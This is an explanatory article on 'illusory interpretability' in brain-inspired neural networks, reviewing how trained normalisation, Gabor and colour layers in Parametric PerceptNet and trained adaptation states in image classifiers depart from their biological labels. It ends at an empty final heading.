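# Illusory interpretability in brain-inspired neural networks

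## Brain-inspired mechanisms and what they are expected to explain

Brain-inspired neural networks are artificial neural networks with at least one part copied from a model of the nervous system, such as an equation that neuroscientists fitted to recordings from neurons, or a wiring pattern from the retina or cortex. Designers borrow such parts to improve performance, and often also because they expect a network to be easier to understand if they already know what the borrowed part does in the brain. Illusory interpretability occurs when a part's familiar form or name leads people to believe, mistakenly, that they understand the network's computation. The phrase is not an established technical term.

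Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2024), in *Parametric PerceptNet*, studied a network that predicts how bad a distorted picture will look to a human viewer. Its first layer is a normalisation layer, meant to lift the dark parts of a scene and compress the bright ones, as the early stages of human vision do. In the version that left all 7.6 million parameters free to change during training, the trained layer hardly did this, and its output plotted against its input was close to a straight line. The network's predictions still correlated with human ratings at 0.76 (ignoring the sign) on a test database of pictures absent from its training. Someone who knew only the architecture diagram would wrongly conclude that the network succeeds by normalising its input.

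### How a network gets its parameters

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. Each number in the new list is the response of one unit, the artificial counterpart of a neuron. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The weights and any other adjustable constants are the layer's parameters.

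Engineers train a network by choosing a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs fall from the desired ones on a set of examples. They compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter and move each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new θ = old θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is a parameter, L the loss and η the step size. Gradient descent repeats this update many times. The rule does not depend on what a layer is for. It updates the constant inside a normalisation layer in the same way as every other parameter, so the constant grows if increasing it lowers the loss.

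The source of a parameter's value matters a great deal, so this report distinguishes three kinds of parameter. Designers fix preset parameters in advance, and training does not change them. Neuroscientists' own models of normalisation mostly use preset parameters. According to *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, modellers normally set by hand the weights that connect the input to each neuron. Bio-initialised parameters start at biologically plausible values, and training then changes them. Trained parameters, in the narrow sense, start at arbitrary values and are then learned.

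*Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (2025) distinguishes networks with brain-like architectures from networks with brain-like learning rules, and notes that brain-like architectures can still use conventional training. Illusory interpretability becomes a risk when a brain-like architecture has parameters set by gradient descent.

### Divisive normalisation

Divisive normalisation divides a unit's response by a constant plus the weighted activity of a group of units. In its barest form,

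y = x / (b + pool)

where x is the drive to the unit, b is a positive constant and "pool" is the weighted activity of the group, which neuroscientists call the normalisation pool. The pool usually includes the unit itself.

David Heeger proposed the normalization model in the early 1990s to explain recordings from primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. As Louie and Glimcher (2019) explain in *Normalization Principles in Computational Neuroscience*, the models of the time treated a V1 cell mainly as a linear filter, so they predicted that its response would keep growing as image contrast rose, whereas a real cell's response levels off. Real cells also respond less to their preferred stimulus when another stimulus is present, even one that would barely excite them alone. Horizontal stripes laid over vertical ones weaken the response of a cell that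 prefers vertical stripes (cross-orientation suppression), and so does a pattern placed around the patch of the visual field that the cell covers (surround suppression).

Division accounts for all of this because the numerator and denominator draw on different inputs. Only stripes near the preferred orientation raise the numerator, while the denominator pools over all orientations and a wider region. The horizontal stripes therefore add almost nothing to x but a good deal to the pool. According to *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), the result keeps the pattern of relative contrast and discards much of the information about overall contrast strength.

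In the cortex the constant is small. Morone, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilization of recurrent neural networks through divisive normalization*, use a version with squared terms,

yᵢ = zᵢ² / (σ² + Σⱼ zⱼ²)

with drives z between 0 and 1, and give the experimental value of σ in V1 as about 0.1. A cell that is active alone then reaches half its maximum response at a tenth of the maximum drive. With a drive of 0.5 its response is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. Add a second cell with the same drive, excited by stripes at right angles, and the first cell's response drops to 0.25/0.51, or 0.49.

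However, the equation does not require a small constant. For example, x can be held at 1 in the bare form while the pool rises from 1 to 10, as if nine equally active neighbours had joined a unit that was active alone.

| Constant b | Output when pool = 1 | Output when pool = 10 | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.099 | about 9.2-fold |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0091 | about 1.09-fold |

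With b = 0.1, the neighbours almost silence the unit. With b = 100, they change its response by only about 9 per cent, and the layer mostly just divides its input by 100, which the next layer can undo with larger weights. Both rows come from the same equation, and a diagram of the network would show the same box for both.

When the pool grows by 1 per cent, the output falls by about pool/(b + pool) per cent. The layer normalises strongly when that fraction is close to 1 and is nearly linear when it is close to 0. The effect of b therefore depends on the size of the pool. With b still at 100 but a pool that runs from 1,000 to 10,000, the output again falls 9.2-fold. Working out which regime a trained layer is in requires b, the weights inside the pool and the activity that real inputs produce in the layer. Training can shrink those weights towards zero, which has the same effect as a large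 b.

Heeger's model explained the behaviour of cells with particular constants. If an engineer copies the equation but trains the constants, the result could be any of a family of functions, some of which barely normalise.

Training can produce layers that normalise. In *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024) added four normalisation layers to a U-Net, a network that here assigned each pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or car. They trained both the constants and the pool weights. They then fed each layer artificial patches of three by three pixels, varying the central pixel while the surround was black, grey or white. In all four layers, a brighter surround lowered the response to the centre. The effect was stronger in the deeper layers, where training had produced a smaller ratio of constant to pool weights.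 The added layers also improved segmentation. In networks trained only on clear daytime scenes and tested in the thickest simulated fog, they raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.40 to 0.48, based on ten training runs.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues write that this behaviour "easily emerged" because the layer had the appropriate equation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the flattened first layer in the image-quality network, from largely the same research group, also used a normalisation equation. The equation makes it possible for a layer to learn to normalise, but something about the task or the rest of the network determines whether it does. The experiment with isolated patches is good evidence that the four layers normalise. It is plausible that this normalisation also produces the gain in fog, but the experiment doesn't test that.

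### Adaptation over time and three visual filters

Temporal adaptation is a change in a unit's response that depends on recent input, usually a reduction when the input repeats. Louie and Glimcher describe a related form of adaptation in the retina, where light-sensitive cells adjust their sensitivity according to the recent average light level, so that their responses depend on contrast with the background rather than absolute brightness.

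Several other borrowed mechanisms are filters, which compute a weighted sum over a patch of the image. The input pattern that a filter unit responds to is called its receptive field.

Colour-opponent channels recode the red, green and blue values of each pixel as one luminance signal and two colour differences, red against green and yellow against blue.

A centre-surround filter has positive weights in a small disc and negative weights in the ring around it, or the reverse. The positive and negative inputs largely cancel when the area is evenly lit, but not when it contains a spot or an edge. Modellers often build the filter by subtracting a broad Gaussian (a bell-shaped bump) from a narrow one. They use it to describe cells in the retina and in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex.

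A Gabor filter is a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges, given by a sine wave multiplied by a Gaussian. It responds best to stripes of one orientation and one spatial frequency (the number of stripes per degree of visual angle), much as simple cells in V1 do.

The image-quality network of Vila-Tomás and colleagues has a layer for each of the three filters, in that order, with one normalisation layer before them all and another after each. As with normalisation, a layer that designers labelled "Gabor" need not contain Gabor filters after training if every weight was free to change.

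### Four claims about a brain-inspired network

Some researchers expect mechanisms borrowed from the brain to make neural networks interpretable. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, present a language model built from locally interacting "neuron particles" and describe it as "designed for interpretability". *Rethinking Intelligence* (2026) includes "high interpretability" in its definition of a brain-like network, which assumes a property that should be measured. *Dual-axis attribution of zebrafish tectal microcircuits for energy-efficient and robust neurocomputing* (2026) takes a more careful approach. It removes parts of a simulated zebrafish circuit to find out what each contributes, then transfers the principle to an artificial module. The removals provide evidence about the simulated circuit, but they don't establish whether a module keeps the same role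 after training has adjusted it inside a different network.

People who call a brain-inspired network a success, or an interpretable one, may have any of these claims in mind:

- The network behaves well.
- The component performs its intended role, the computation that the designers expected of it.
- The component's parameters match biology.
- A person can understand what the component computes.

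Claims about a network's performance, a component's role and the match with biology each need their own evidence. Test scores show whether the network performs well, but they don't establish what the component does, as the flattened normalisation layer demonstrates, or whether the network works as the brain does. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) notes that networks trained on recordings of brain activity may reach high accuracy by shortcuts that the brain does not use. Parameters taken from vision science don't guarantee a high score either. When Vila-Tomás and colleagues preset every parameter of a more constrained version of their network to such values, its correlation with human ratings on the same test database was only 0.53.

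A component can lose its intended role by going unused. Its job can also end up shared among layers that each had a different job, which Vila-Tomás and colleagues call feature spreading.

The match with biology and human understanding are the easiest pair to confuse, but a layer can depart from biology and still be interpretable. The flattened layer multiplies its input by a nearly constant factor, a very simple operation that is easy to see in a plot of output against input. The layer no longer resembles the eye, and its label is now misleading, but people can still understand what it does. Vila-Tomás and colleagues tend to treat a loss of biological resemblance as a loss of interpretability, describing a trained layer as hard or impossible to interpret when it no longer has the form known from vision science. That standard suits their purpose of modelling human vision, but it is too strict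 as a test of whether people can understand a network, because a filter that doesn't match biology may still have a simple description.

The brain is itself hard to interpret. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) concedes that biological neural networks would be difficult to describe as interpretable in the sense applied to artificial ones, and attributes this to a mismatch between the functions that neurons compute and the functions that human mathematics is built from. A network could therefore copy a biological neuron exactly and be no easier to understand.

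Seet and colleagues also set a stricter standard than resemblance. On the account they adopt, understanding a mechanism means having a simpler causal description of it that correctly predicts what happens when someone directly changes the network's internal values. For example, the description "this layer divides each response by the activity of its neighbours" predicts that raising the neighbours' activity will cut the response sharply. In the worked example, this prediction holds for the layer with b = 0.1 but fails for the layer with b = 100, for which "this layer divides its input by about a hundred" would meet the standard.

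Illusory interpretability differs from the "interpretability illusions" described in research on trained networks, which come from the method of analysis. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT and found that a seemingly consistent pattern could be illusory. With a brain-inspired mechanism, the mechanism's name or equation can mislead people before they do any analysis.

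## An image-quality model that lost its biological structure in training

The flattened normalisation layer comes from one version of Parametric PerceptNet, a network that predicts how people rate damaged pictures. Vila-Tomás and colleagues trained the same basic design with tight, loose and no constraints. Comparing the results shows which parts of the biological structure survived training.

### Predicting human ratings

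Researchers build a rating database by damaging each of a small set of good pictures in known ways, such as by adding noise or changing the brightness. They ask many people how each damaged copy compares with its original, and record the average answer as the pair's mean opinion score. Vila-Tomás and colleagues used the TID2008 database for training. It has 25 originals, each with 17 kinds of damage at four strengths, for a total of 1,700 pairs.

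The network transforms each picture of a pair into a long list of responses. Its prediction is the distance between the two lists:

d = ‖f(original) − f(damaged)‖

That is, d is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in the two lists. A good network gives a large d where people see a large difference. *Parametric Deep Learning* (Vila Tomás, 2023), a master's thesis on an earlier form of the network, bases the loss on the Pearson correlation between d and the mean opinion score. Better-looking copies get higher scores, so d should fall as the score rises, and a perfect network would reach a correlation of −1. The correlations below omit the minus sign.

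For each pair, this loss compares one distance from the network with one human score. It doesn't directly constrain any layer before the last. It also doesn't constrain the overall scale of the distances, since doubling all of them leaves the correlation unchanged.

In an earlier network, PerceptNet, each layer was meant to carry out a particular step of early human vision, but Vila Tomás reports that the trained weights did not converge to those steps. To fix this, he built the intended form into the layer. An ordinary 11-by-11-pixel filter has 121 separately trained weights for each input channel. A Gabor filter of the same size needs only seven numbers, including its frequency and orientation, from which the program computes the 121 weights. Training can rotate the filter or narrow its stripes, but it always remains a Gabor filter, which biological initialisation alone would not guarantee.

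### The eight layers

Parametric PerceptNet has seven layers modeled on the visual pathway from the eye to V1, plus a set of output gains that Vila-Tomás and colleagues count as an eighth layer.

| Layer | Intended role | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Brightness normalisation | Lift dark values and compress bright ones, identically for red, green and blue | 2 |
| 2. Colour | Recode red, green and blue as luminance, red–green and yellow–blue | 9 |
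| 3. Colour normalisation | Rescale each of the three channels by its own activity | 6 |
| 4. Centre-surround | Respond to spots and edges, like cells in the retina and lateral geniculate nucleus | 27 |
| 5. Spatial normalisation | Divide each response by nearby activity in the same channel | 9 |
| 6. Gabor | Respond to stripes of particular orientations and frequencies, like simple cells in V1 | 456 |
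| 7. V1 normalisation | Divide by activity that is close in position, frequency and orientation | 425 |
| 8. Final scaling | Multiply each of the 128 output channels by its own gain | 128 |

All the normalisation layers use a variant of divisive normalisation with squares and a square root:

y = x / √(b + pool of squared activity)

The brightness layer is the simplest case, because each pixel's pool contains only the pixel itself. The preset values are 0.1 for the constant and 0.5 for the pool weight, so y = x / √(0.1 + 0.5x²). For pixel values between 0 and 1, a step from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the output from 0.31 to 0.58, while a step from 0.9 to 1.0 raises it only from 1.27 to 1.29. The same increase in brightness therefore changes the output about eleven times as much in the shadows as in the highlights, as the designers intended.

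The colour normalisation follows von Kries's idea that the visual system rescales each colour signal separately, which helps white paper keep looking white under a yellowish lamp. Vila-Tomás and colleagues preset it to compress the luminance channel and leave the two colour channels unchanged. They chose the widths of the centre-surround filters so that each channel passed roughly the range of spatial frequencies people are sensitive to.

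The Gabor layer has 64 filters for luminance (four frequencies, eight orientations and two phases) and 32 for each colour channel, which has only two frequencies. The pool weights in the V1 normalisation fall off as a Gaussian with distance in space, frequency and orientation, so a unit tuned to fine vertical stripes is suppressed most by neighbours with similar tuning. Computing these weights requires the frequency and orientation of every input, which are known because the previous layer is made of Gabor filters.

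### Three versions and their scores

The unconstrained version has the same sequence of layers, but every weight is free, which gives it 7,598,852 parameters. About 95 per cent of them are pool weights in the V1 normalisation, judging by how much the total falls when that layer uses its Gaussian form. The network has nearly 4,500 parameters for each rating in its training data.

The fully trained version has the constrained forms, starts from the biologically plausible values and trains all 1,062 parameters. The partly trained version keeps 934 of them at their preset values and trains only the 128 final gains.

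Vila-Tomás and colleagues compared them on three databases. TID2013 has 3,000 pairs made from the same 25 originals as the training data, with additional kinds of damage. KADID has 10,125 pairs made from 81 other originals, so it is a much better test of how well a network performs on new pictures.

| Version | Parameters trained | TID2008 (training) | TID2013 (validation) | KADID (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
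| Unconstrained | 7,598,852 | 0.961 | 0.899 | 0.755 |
| Fully trained | 1,062 | 0.928 | 0.890 | 0.796 |
| Partly trained | 128 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.713 |
| Nothing trained | 0 | 0.417 | 0.463 | 0.527 |
| Estimated human consistency | – | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The unconstrained version fits the training ratings best, but its score drops the most on new pictures. The fully trained version scores higher than it on KADID with about one seven-thousandth of the parameters. Even the partly trained version beats the 0.660 that SSIM, a widely used formula for image similarity, scores on KADID.

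The bottom row estimates how well a noisy repeat of the rating experiment would agree with the original, assuming that ratings are normally distributed. Vila-Tomás and colleagues drew an artificial score for every pair from a normal distribution with that pair's mean and standard deviation from the databases, correlated these scores with the published means, and averaged the correlation over many repeats. They call the result the maximum attainable correlation and treat anything above it as superhuman. But it is not an upper limit, because a network that reproduced the published means exactly would correlate with them at 1. The unconstrained version's fall from 0.961 to 0.755 is better evidence that it overfits.

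Vila-Tomás and colleagues also trained 25 networks with different combinations of free and constrained layers. On TID2013 the correlations ran only from 0.887 to 0.908, although the smallest network had 938 parameters and the largest 7.6 million. On the training data, every network that beat the unconstrained one had Gabor filters, so they conclude that the Gabor form helps. On TID2013, however, eleven networks beat the unconstrained one, and four of those, including the best of the 25, have free filters in place of the Gabors. Networks with very different internal structures scored almost the same, so the scores are little reason to prefer one structure over another.

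### How much performance the preset values cost

In a separate experiment, Vila-Tomás and colleagues froze the first layer of the constrained network at its preset values and trained the rest. They then repeated this with the first two layers frozen, and so on until no layers were left to train.

| Layers left at preset values | Parameters trained | TID2008 | TID2013 | KADID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
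| None | 1,062 | 0.926 | 0.882 | 0.797 |
| 1 | 1,060 | 0.922 | 0.877 | 0.767 |
| 1–2 | 1,051 | 0.910 | 0.881 | 0.789 |
| 1–3 | 1,045 | 0.886 | 0.864 | 0.776 |
| 1–4 | 1,018 | 0.886 | 0.855 | 0.745 |
| 1–5 | 1,009 | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.729 |
| 1–6 | 553 | 0.847 | 0.818 | 0.708 |
| 1–7 | 128 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.713 |
| 1–8 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.463 | 0.527 |

Most of the improvement comes from training the 128 final gains. On KADID, training them alone raises the correlation from 0.527 to 0.713, and training the other 934 parameters as well adds another 0.084. Keeping seven layers in the form that vision science gives them therefore means giving up roughly 0.084 in correlation. That loss isn't negligible, but someone who needed an interpretable model might well accept it.

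Vila-Tomás and colleagues read the table as showing that performance falls as the constraints grow, and that even the version with seven preset layers comes very close to human consistency. The overall downward trend is clear, but the individual steps are less so. On KADID, presetting the brightness layer lowers performance by 0.030, and then presetting the colour layer as well raises it by 0.022. Differences of that size between neighbouring rows could easily be chance. The version with seven preset layers falls short of the estimate of human consistency on all three databases, by 0.02 to 0.07.

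Results on the training data, TID2008, hint at which preset values conflict with the loss. Presetting the centre-surround filters does not lower the score once the layers before them are fixed. Presetting the normalisation layers on either side of them lowers it by 0.024 and 0.023.

### What training did to each layer

Vila-Tomás and colleagues passed one photograph, with a darkened region, through all three versions and plotted the responses of each layer, along with the filters and the input-output curves. In the partly trained version, the seven preset layers necessarily performed the functions they were labelled with, but the other two versions gave more surprising results.

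The unconstrained brightness layer had a separate curve for each of red, green and blue. The curves were nearly straight, but they differed from one another, so the layer changed the picture's colours. Vila-Tomás and colleagues suspect that the database has a systematic bias towards some colour direction, and that the layer learned to correct or exploit it. The fully trained version uses a single curve for all three colours, so it cannot tint the picture at this layer.

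The colour layer shows that a layer can start with a biological structure and lose part of it in training. In the fully trained version, it began with one luminance channel and two colour channels, but training turned the yellow–blue channel into a second luminance channel, leaving only one colour channel. Vila-Tomás and colleagues find this unsurprising, since luminance matters more than colour for judging the kinds of damage in TID2008. The unconstrained version ended up closer to the textbook description, with two of the three rows of its colour matrix resembling those of Jameson and Hurvich, the vision scientists whose values served as the preset.

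The change also affected colour normalisation in the fully trained version. The preset layer compresses luminance and leaves colour unchanged. After training, the layer was substantially more non-linear for the surviving colour channel than for the two luminance channels, the reverse of the preset.

The unconstrained centre-surround filters had no recognisable structure, and the layer scrambled the photograph's spatial layout. The fully trained version kept its centre-surround filters, because the constraint allowed nothing else, but the filters of the first and last channels had swapped places. Vila-Tomás and colleagues could think of no practical advantage in the swap, and it makes little difference when both channels carry luminance. In both constrained versions, the spatial normalisation after the filters still removed most of the darkening from the photograph.

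In the Gabor layer, the unconstrained version had many near-duplicate responses with no clear orientation or frequency, and its filters covered a smaller range of orientations and frequencies. The fully trained version's filters were still Gabors, but training had mixed their input channels, which the preset values kept separate. If the yellow–blue channel from an earlier layer now carries something else, the Gabor filters set up for yellow–blue input have to change too.

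Physiologists who measure a receptive field in V1 capture the combined effect of everything between the eye and the cell. The designers imposed the Gabor form on only one layer, so the layers before it could have distorted the combined response. To check, Vila-Tomás and colleagues searched for the input image that most strongly excited the central unit of each channel. The resulting patterns looked like Gabors, so the earlier layers had not spoiled the form.

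In the fully trained version, the V1 normalisation lost some of its selectivity. The preset values gave most weight to similar orientations, but after training, the pool for some orientations weighted all others equally. This probably doesn't count as a loss of biological structure. The denominator in Heeger's model also pools over all orientations, so training moved the layer from one biological model towards another.

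In the final scaling, many of the 128 gains became zero during training and a few increased considerably. Vila-Tomás and colleagues suggest that this selects the frequencies and orientations most useful for predicting the ratings.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues describe the general pattern as feature spreading, and colour is the clearest example. The brightness layer took on some colour processing in the unconstrained version, and the Gabor layer did in the fully trained version. However, the plots do not establish that the whole network still performs the original function in more places, as "spreading" suggests. The yellow–blue signal may have moved elsewhere, or training may have discarded it because keeping it did little to reduce the loss. The zeroed output channels seem to fit the second explanation better.

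### A plausible part and an implausible whole

Seven of the partly trained version's layers are biological by construction, and Vila-Tomás and colleagues describe this version as fully interpretable. They also found that training just the final gains destroyed a plausible contrast sensitivity, so this version may not be as safe a choice as it looks.

Contrast sensitivity is the reciprocal of the faintest contrast at which an observer can detect a pattern. According to Hernández Cámara (2025), in *Perceptual Alignment in Artificial Vision*, human sensitivity peaks at middle spatial frequencies, around three to six stripes per degree of visual angle, and is lower for coarser and finer stripes. To find the equivalent in a network that measures distances, one can show it a faint grating and a plain grey field and compute d. If Bₖ is the gain of output channel k, and Δₖ is the difference between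 the two pictures in that channel before the gain applies,

d² = Σₖ Bₖ² Δₖ²

The earlier layers determine Δₖ, and the final 128 gains set how much each channel contributes to d. Even if the earlier layers are exactly right, and their centre-surround filters pass the frequencies that people see best, the gains can remove those frequencies from the result. If fine stripes mainly excite channels whose gains are near zero, d is near zero too, and the network treats the grating as a grey field.

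Between the untrained network and the partly trained version, the correlation with human ratings on TID2013 rose from 0.463 to 0.808, while the network became less human-like on one of the most basic measurements in vision science. Hernández Cámara used the same correlation to track how closely CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, agreed with low-level human perception during training. The correlation is a reasonable measure of agreement about damaged photographs, but Parametric PerceptNet shows that it can rise while another low-level property gets worse.

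*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* (2018) had reported the same kind of failure years earlier in a cascade of linear and non-linear layers. One layer combined a wavelet transform (a set of filters at several scales and orientations) with divisive normalisation, and the researchers had fitted it to maximise the correlation with human opinion on a large image-quality database. The fitted layer failed to reproduce basic cross-masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see, although this is the best-known effect that divisive normalisation is supposed to explain.

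*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* argues that there are so many possible pictures that any database of natural ones will contain too few examples of some basic effects, so a model can fit the database well without reproducing those effects. Simple artificial patterns made this failure obvious and provided a way to correct it. The same argument plausibly explains what happened to contrast sensitivity in Parametric PerceptNet, since photographs with noise or blur seldom isolate one spatial frequency at the threshold of visibility.

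### Training on responses instead of ratings

If correlation with ratings constrains the inner layers too weakly, a stricter training target should help. Vila-Tomás and colleagues tested this in a follow-up simulation by training an unconstrained network to reproduce all of the partly trained version's final-layer responses. The network recovered biological-looking filters.

The teacher provides far more information than the ratings do. A rating is one number for a pair of pictures. The teacher's final layer has 128 channels, and two rounds of pooling have cut the number of positions to a sixteenth, so each picture has eight target values per pixel, or 1.6 million for a picture of 500 by 400 pixels. The targets are also separate for each channel, so the network has to match the responses to vertical and horizontal stripes separately, whereas with ratings it only has to get the total right.

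The simulation shows that the unconstrained network can represent biological filters and that gradient descent can find them, so neither the unconstrained weights nor the training method can be the whole cause of the original result.

The test was also easy in some respects. The teacher had the same sequence of layers as the student, so a solution with Gabor filters in the right place was certain to exist. Researchers have no such guarantee with a brain, and they can't record all of its responses to a picture without noise. The partly trained version of the teacher had also already lost its plausible contrast sensitivity. A student that copied all its responses perfectly would produce the same distances, and so the same implausible sensitivity, even though its filters would look right.

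Free filters sometimes come to resemble biological ones without being designed to. Vila Tomás points to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 whose early layers developed Gabor-like filters as it learned to recognise objects. He asks why designers who want such filters don't simply specify them. His own experiments show that the effect is unreliable. He trained a very small classifier with free filters on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, and the filters had no particular shape. A version with Gabor filters imposed was slightly more accurate, at 67 per cent against 65, with less than a tenth of the parameters.

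### How far the conclusion holds

Vila-Tomás and colleagues conclude from the drift of the layers that "the deep learning approach is inherently flawed" and that researchers should evaluate and train models on more than regression, meaning the fitting of ratings. Their recommendation is well supported, but their claim about deep learning is too broad. The best evidence against it is their own simulation, in which an unconstrained network trained by the usual method recovered the filters when it had a richer target.

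The evidence for the drift is also mostly visual. Vila-Tomás and colleagues describe plots but do not measure how far each layer moved. Most of their layer-by-layer comparison rests on the responses to a single photograph, which they chose because it shows the expected effects well. Some changes hardly need such a measurement because they are clear from the parameters, such as two equal rows in a colour matrix or a gain of zero. Judgments that a filter has no structure, or that a response looks more diffuse, are more subjective. The comparison of pools omits the V1 pool of the unconstrained version, which holds most of that version's parameters, because the comparison only works for the constrained form.

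Another weakness is that each configuration has a single correlation, with no spread over repeated runs. The fully trained version appears in two experiments, with correlations of 0.890 and 0.882 on TID2013, which suggests that repeating the training shifts the score by about 0.01. The 25 networks with different constraints span only 0.021, so some of the differences between them may be run-to-run variation. The changes in the inner layers may also vary between runs. If luminance matters most for these ratings, another run should also lose a colour channel, though perhaps a different one. The swapped centre-surround filters are more likely to be an accident of one run.

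Like the flattened layer, the fully trained network can still be understood even though it has drifted away from biology. Vila-Tomás and colleagues argue that if the colour layer does not converge to something interpretable, no later layer can be interpreted in terms of opponent colours. That is correct, but it only rules out describing the layers with their original biological labels. They also say that the constrained form lets them see how each layer of the fully trained version affects the next, which is much of what someone interpreting the network wants to know.

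The trained colour layer multiplies three colour values by a matrix to produce three new ones. When two rows of that matrix are equal, the layer produces only two independent numbers, so there is a direction in colour space along which its output does not change. If two pictures differ only along that direction after the brightness layer, they get identical responses in the colour layer and every later layer, and d is exactly zero. Anyone can predict this colour-blindness from the layer's nine weights, but a reader who trusted the label "opponent colours" would expect the network to tell the two pictures apart.

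## Temporal adaptation in object-recognition networks

Parametric PerceptNet responds to a picture in the same way whatever came before it. A network with temporal adaptation needs a record of earlier inputs that affects its response to the next one. Training that sets how strongly this record affects the response, and how long it lasts, may improve performance without producing the weaker response to repetition that neuroscientists see in the brain.

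In *Incorporating intrinsic suppression in deep neural networks captures dynamics of adaptation*, Vinken, Boix and Kreiman (2020) added a simple memory of this kind to image classifiers. They studied it first with preset parameters, then with trained ones in a separate experiment.

### A suppression state with preset values

The preset experiments used AlexNet, with ordinary weights that came from earlier training on photographs. Vinken and colleagues gave every unit before the output layer an extra number s, a running average of the unit's own past responses, and subtracted a multiple of it from the unit's input:

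sₜ = α sₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) rₜ₋₁

rₜ = φ(b + W xₜ − β sₜ)

Here r is the unit's response, x the input to its layer, W and b the ordinary weights and constant, and φ a function that replaces negative values with zero. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and the state changes more slowly when α is higher. The state suppresses the response when β is positive, enhances it when β is negative, and has no effect when β is zero. This mechanism is known as additive suppression. It is "intrinsic" to the unit because the state depends only on the unit's own history.

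Vinken and colleagues set α to 0.96 and β to 0.7 in every unit. If the drive b + Wx stays at 1, the first response is 1 and later responses fall towards 1/(1 + β), or 0.59, getting halfway there in about ten steps. Once the input stops, the state takes about 17 steps to halve.

Vinken and colleagues chose these values to make suppression build up and fade gradually, rather than measuring them in neurons. Other modellers have since borrowed them. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* uses the same pair, while *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* keeps α at 0.96 but lowers β to 0.06.

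With α at 0.96 and β at 0.7, Vinken and colleagues' network reproduced a wide range of findings. Cells in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, respond less to a face that repeats the previous one. Units in AlexNet's fifth layer did the same, though the average difference in response between new and repeated faces was smaller, at 0.07 on a normalised scale compared with 0.11 in the cells. In rats, a rare picture evokes a larger response than a common one, and the gap is wider in a later visual area than in V1. The gap also widened from layer to layer in the network, but only when more than one layer had the suppression state.

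The network also showed perceptual aftereffects. People who have looked at a male face tend to see the next face as more female. When Vinken and colleagues showed the network a male face and then tested it on a series of faces that morph from male to female, the boundary between the two categories moved about 30 percentage points towards the male end.

Some units in the deeper layers responded more strongly after adaptation, even though the equation with a positive β can only lower a unit's response to a given input. A unit that strongly preferred male faces, for example, became more active after a female face. Vinken and colleagues explain this as disinhibition, in which the female face had weakened the responses of other units that normally inhibit the male-preferring one. When they gave the suppression state to one layer at a time to find the source of the effect, responses fell within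 that layer and enhancement appeared only in the layers after it. Someone who knew the equation and both parameters would still have needed this experiment to see what the mechanism did to the whole network.

### Training the suppression state

To find out whether a network would learn to suppress, Vinken and colleagues used a task in which suppression is useful. They hid hand-drawn doodles of apples, cars, faces, fish and flowers in random noise. Each trial showed an adapter (a picture of noise alone), then a blank, then a doodle in noise. If the noise is the same both times, a system that responds less to what it has just seen should recognise the doodle more easily. Fifteen people identified 59.7 per cent of the doodles with no adapter, and about 9 percentage points more after seeing the same noise. The preset AlexNet improved too, although Vinken and colleagues had to lower β from 0.7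 to 0.1 to match the human gain.

They then trained a smaller network on the task, with one α and one β for each of its four layers. Every β started at zero, so the network began with no adaptation, and training could make β positive or negative. Across 30 random starts, the average trained β was positive. Suppression was particularly strong in the first two layers, where β was high and α was low. The network classified 97.9 per cent of new doodles correctly, compared with 74.8 per cent for a network without the state.

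This is good evidence that a trained mechanism kept its intended role. The first picture can affect the response to the third only through the suppression state, and a positive β means that the state suppresses. A single number per layer is therefore enough to determine whether the mechanism works as intended, which is rarely possible with thousands of free weights.

The trained α was nonetheless far from the preset 0.96, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose a unit gives response r to the adapter and is silent during the blank. By the time the test picture arrives, its state is α(1 − α)r, so the amount subtracted is

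β α (1 − α) r

With the preset values this comes to less than 3 per cent of r, far too little to remove the noise. The product α(1 − α) reaches its maximum of 0.25 at α = 0.5, so β would have to be at least 4 for one layer to cancel the noise completely. A trial with only three steps therefore needs a faster state and stronger suppression. Because the trained α depends on how many steps the experimenters choose for a trial, reading it as an estimate of how fast neurons adapt would be a mistake.

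Vinken and colleagues also trained a network with lateral recurrence in place of the suppression state. Each unit receives the previous responses of other units in its layer, through trained weights V that can have either sign:

rₜ = φ(b + W xₜ + V rₜ₋₁)

In the convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position in the image, V mixes the 32 channels at a single position. In the last hidden layer, it connects every unit to every other. This gives the network 1,051,648 recurrent weights, compared with eight adaptation parameters in the other network.

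The two networks were equally accurate on noise like that in their training. The recurrent network did much worse when the noise was stronger, came from a different distribution, or had a constant added to it. The number of weights can't fully explain this, because a version cut down to eight recurrent weights also failed to generalise.

Vinken and colleagues then checked for repetition suppression using clean doodles. In every network, a doodle evoked a smaller response when it repeated the previous one than when it differed from it. In the third and fourth layers of the full recurrent network, however, the second response was larger than the first whether or not the doodle was repeated, and the increase was a little smaller for repeated doodles. If they had compared only repeated with unrepeated doodles, the recurrent network would have seemed to suppress repetition like the brain.

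### Digits in noise

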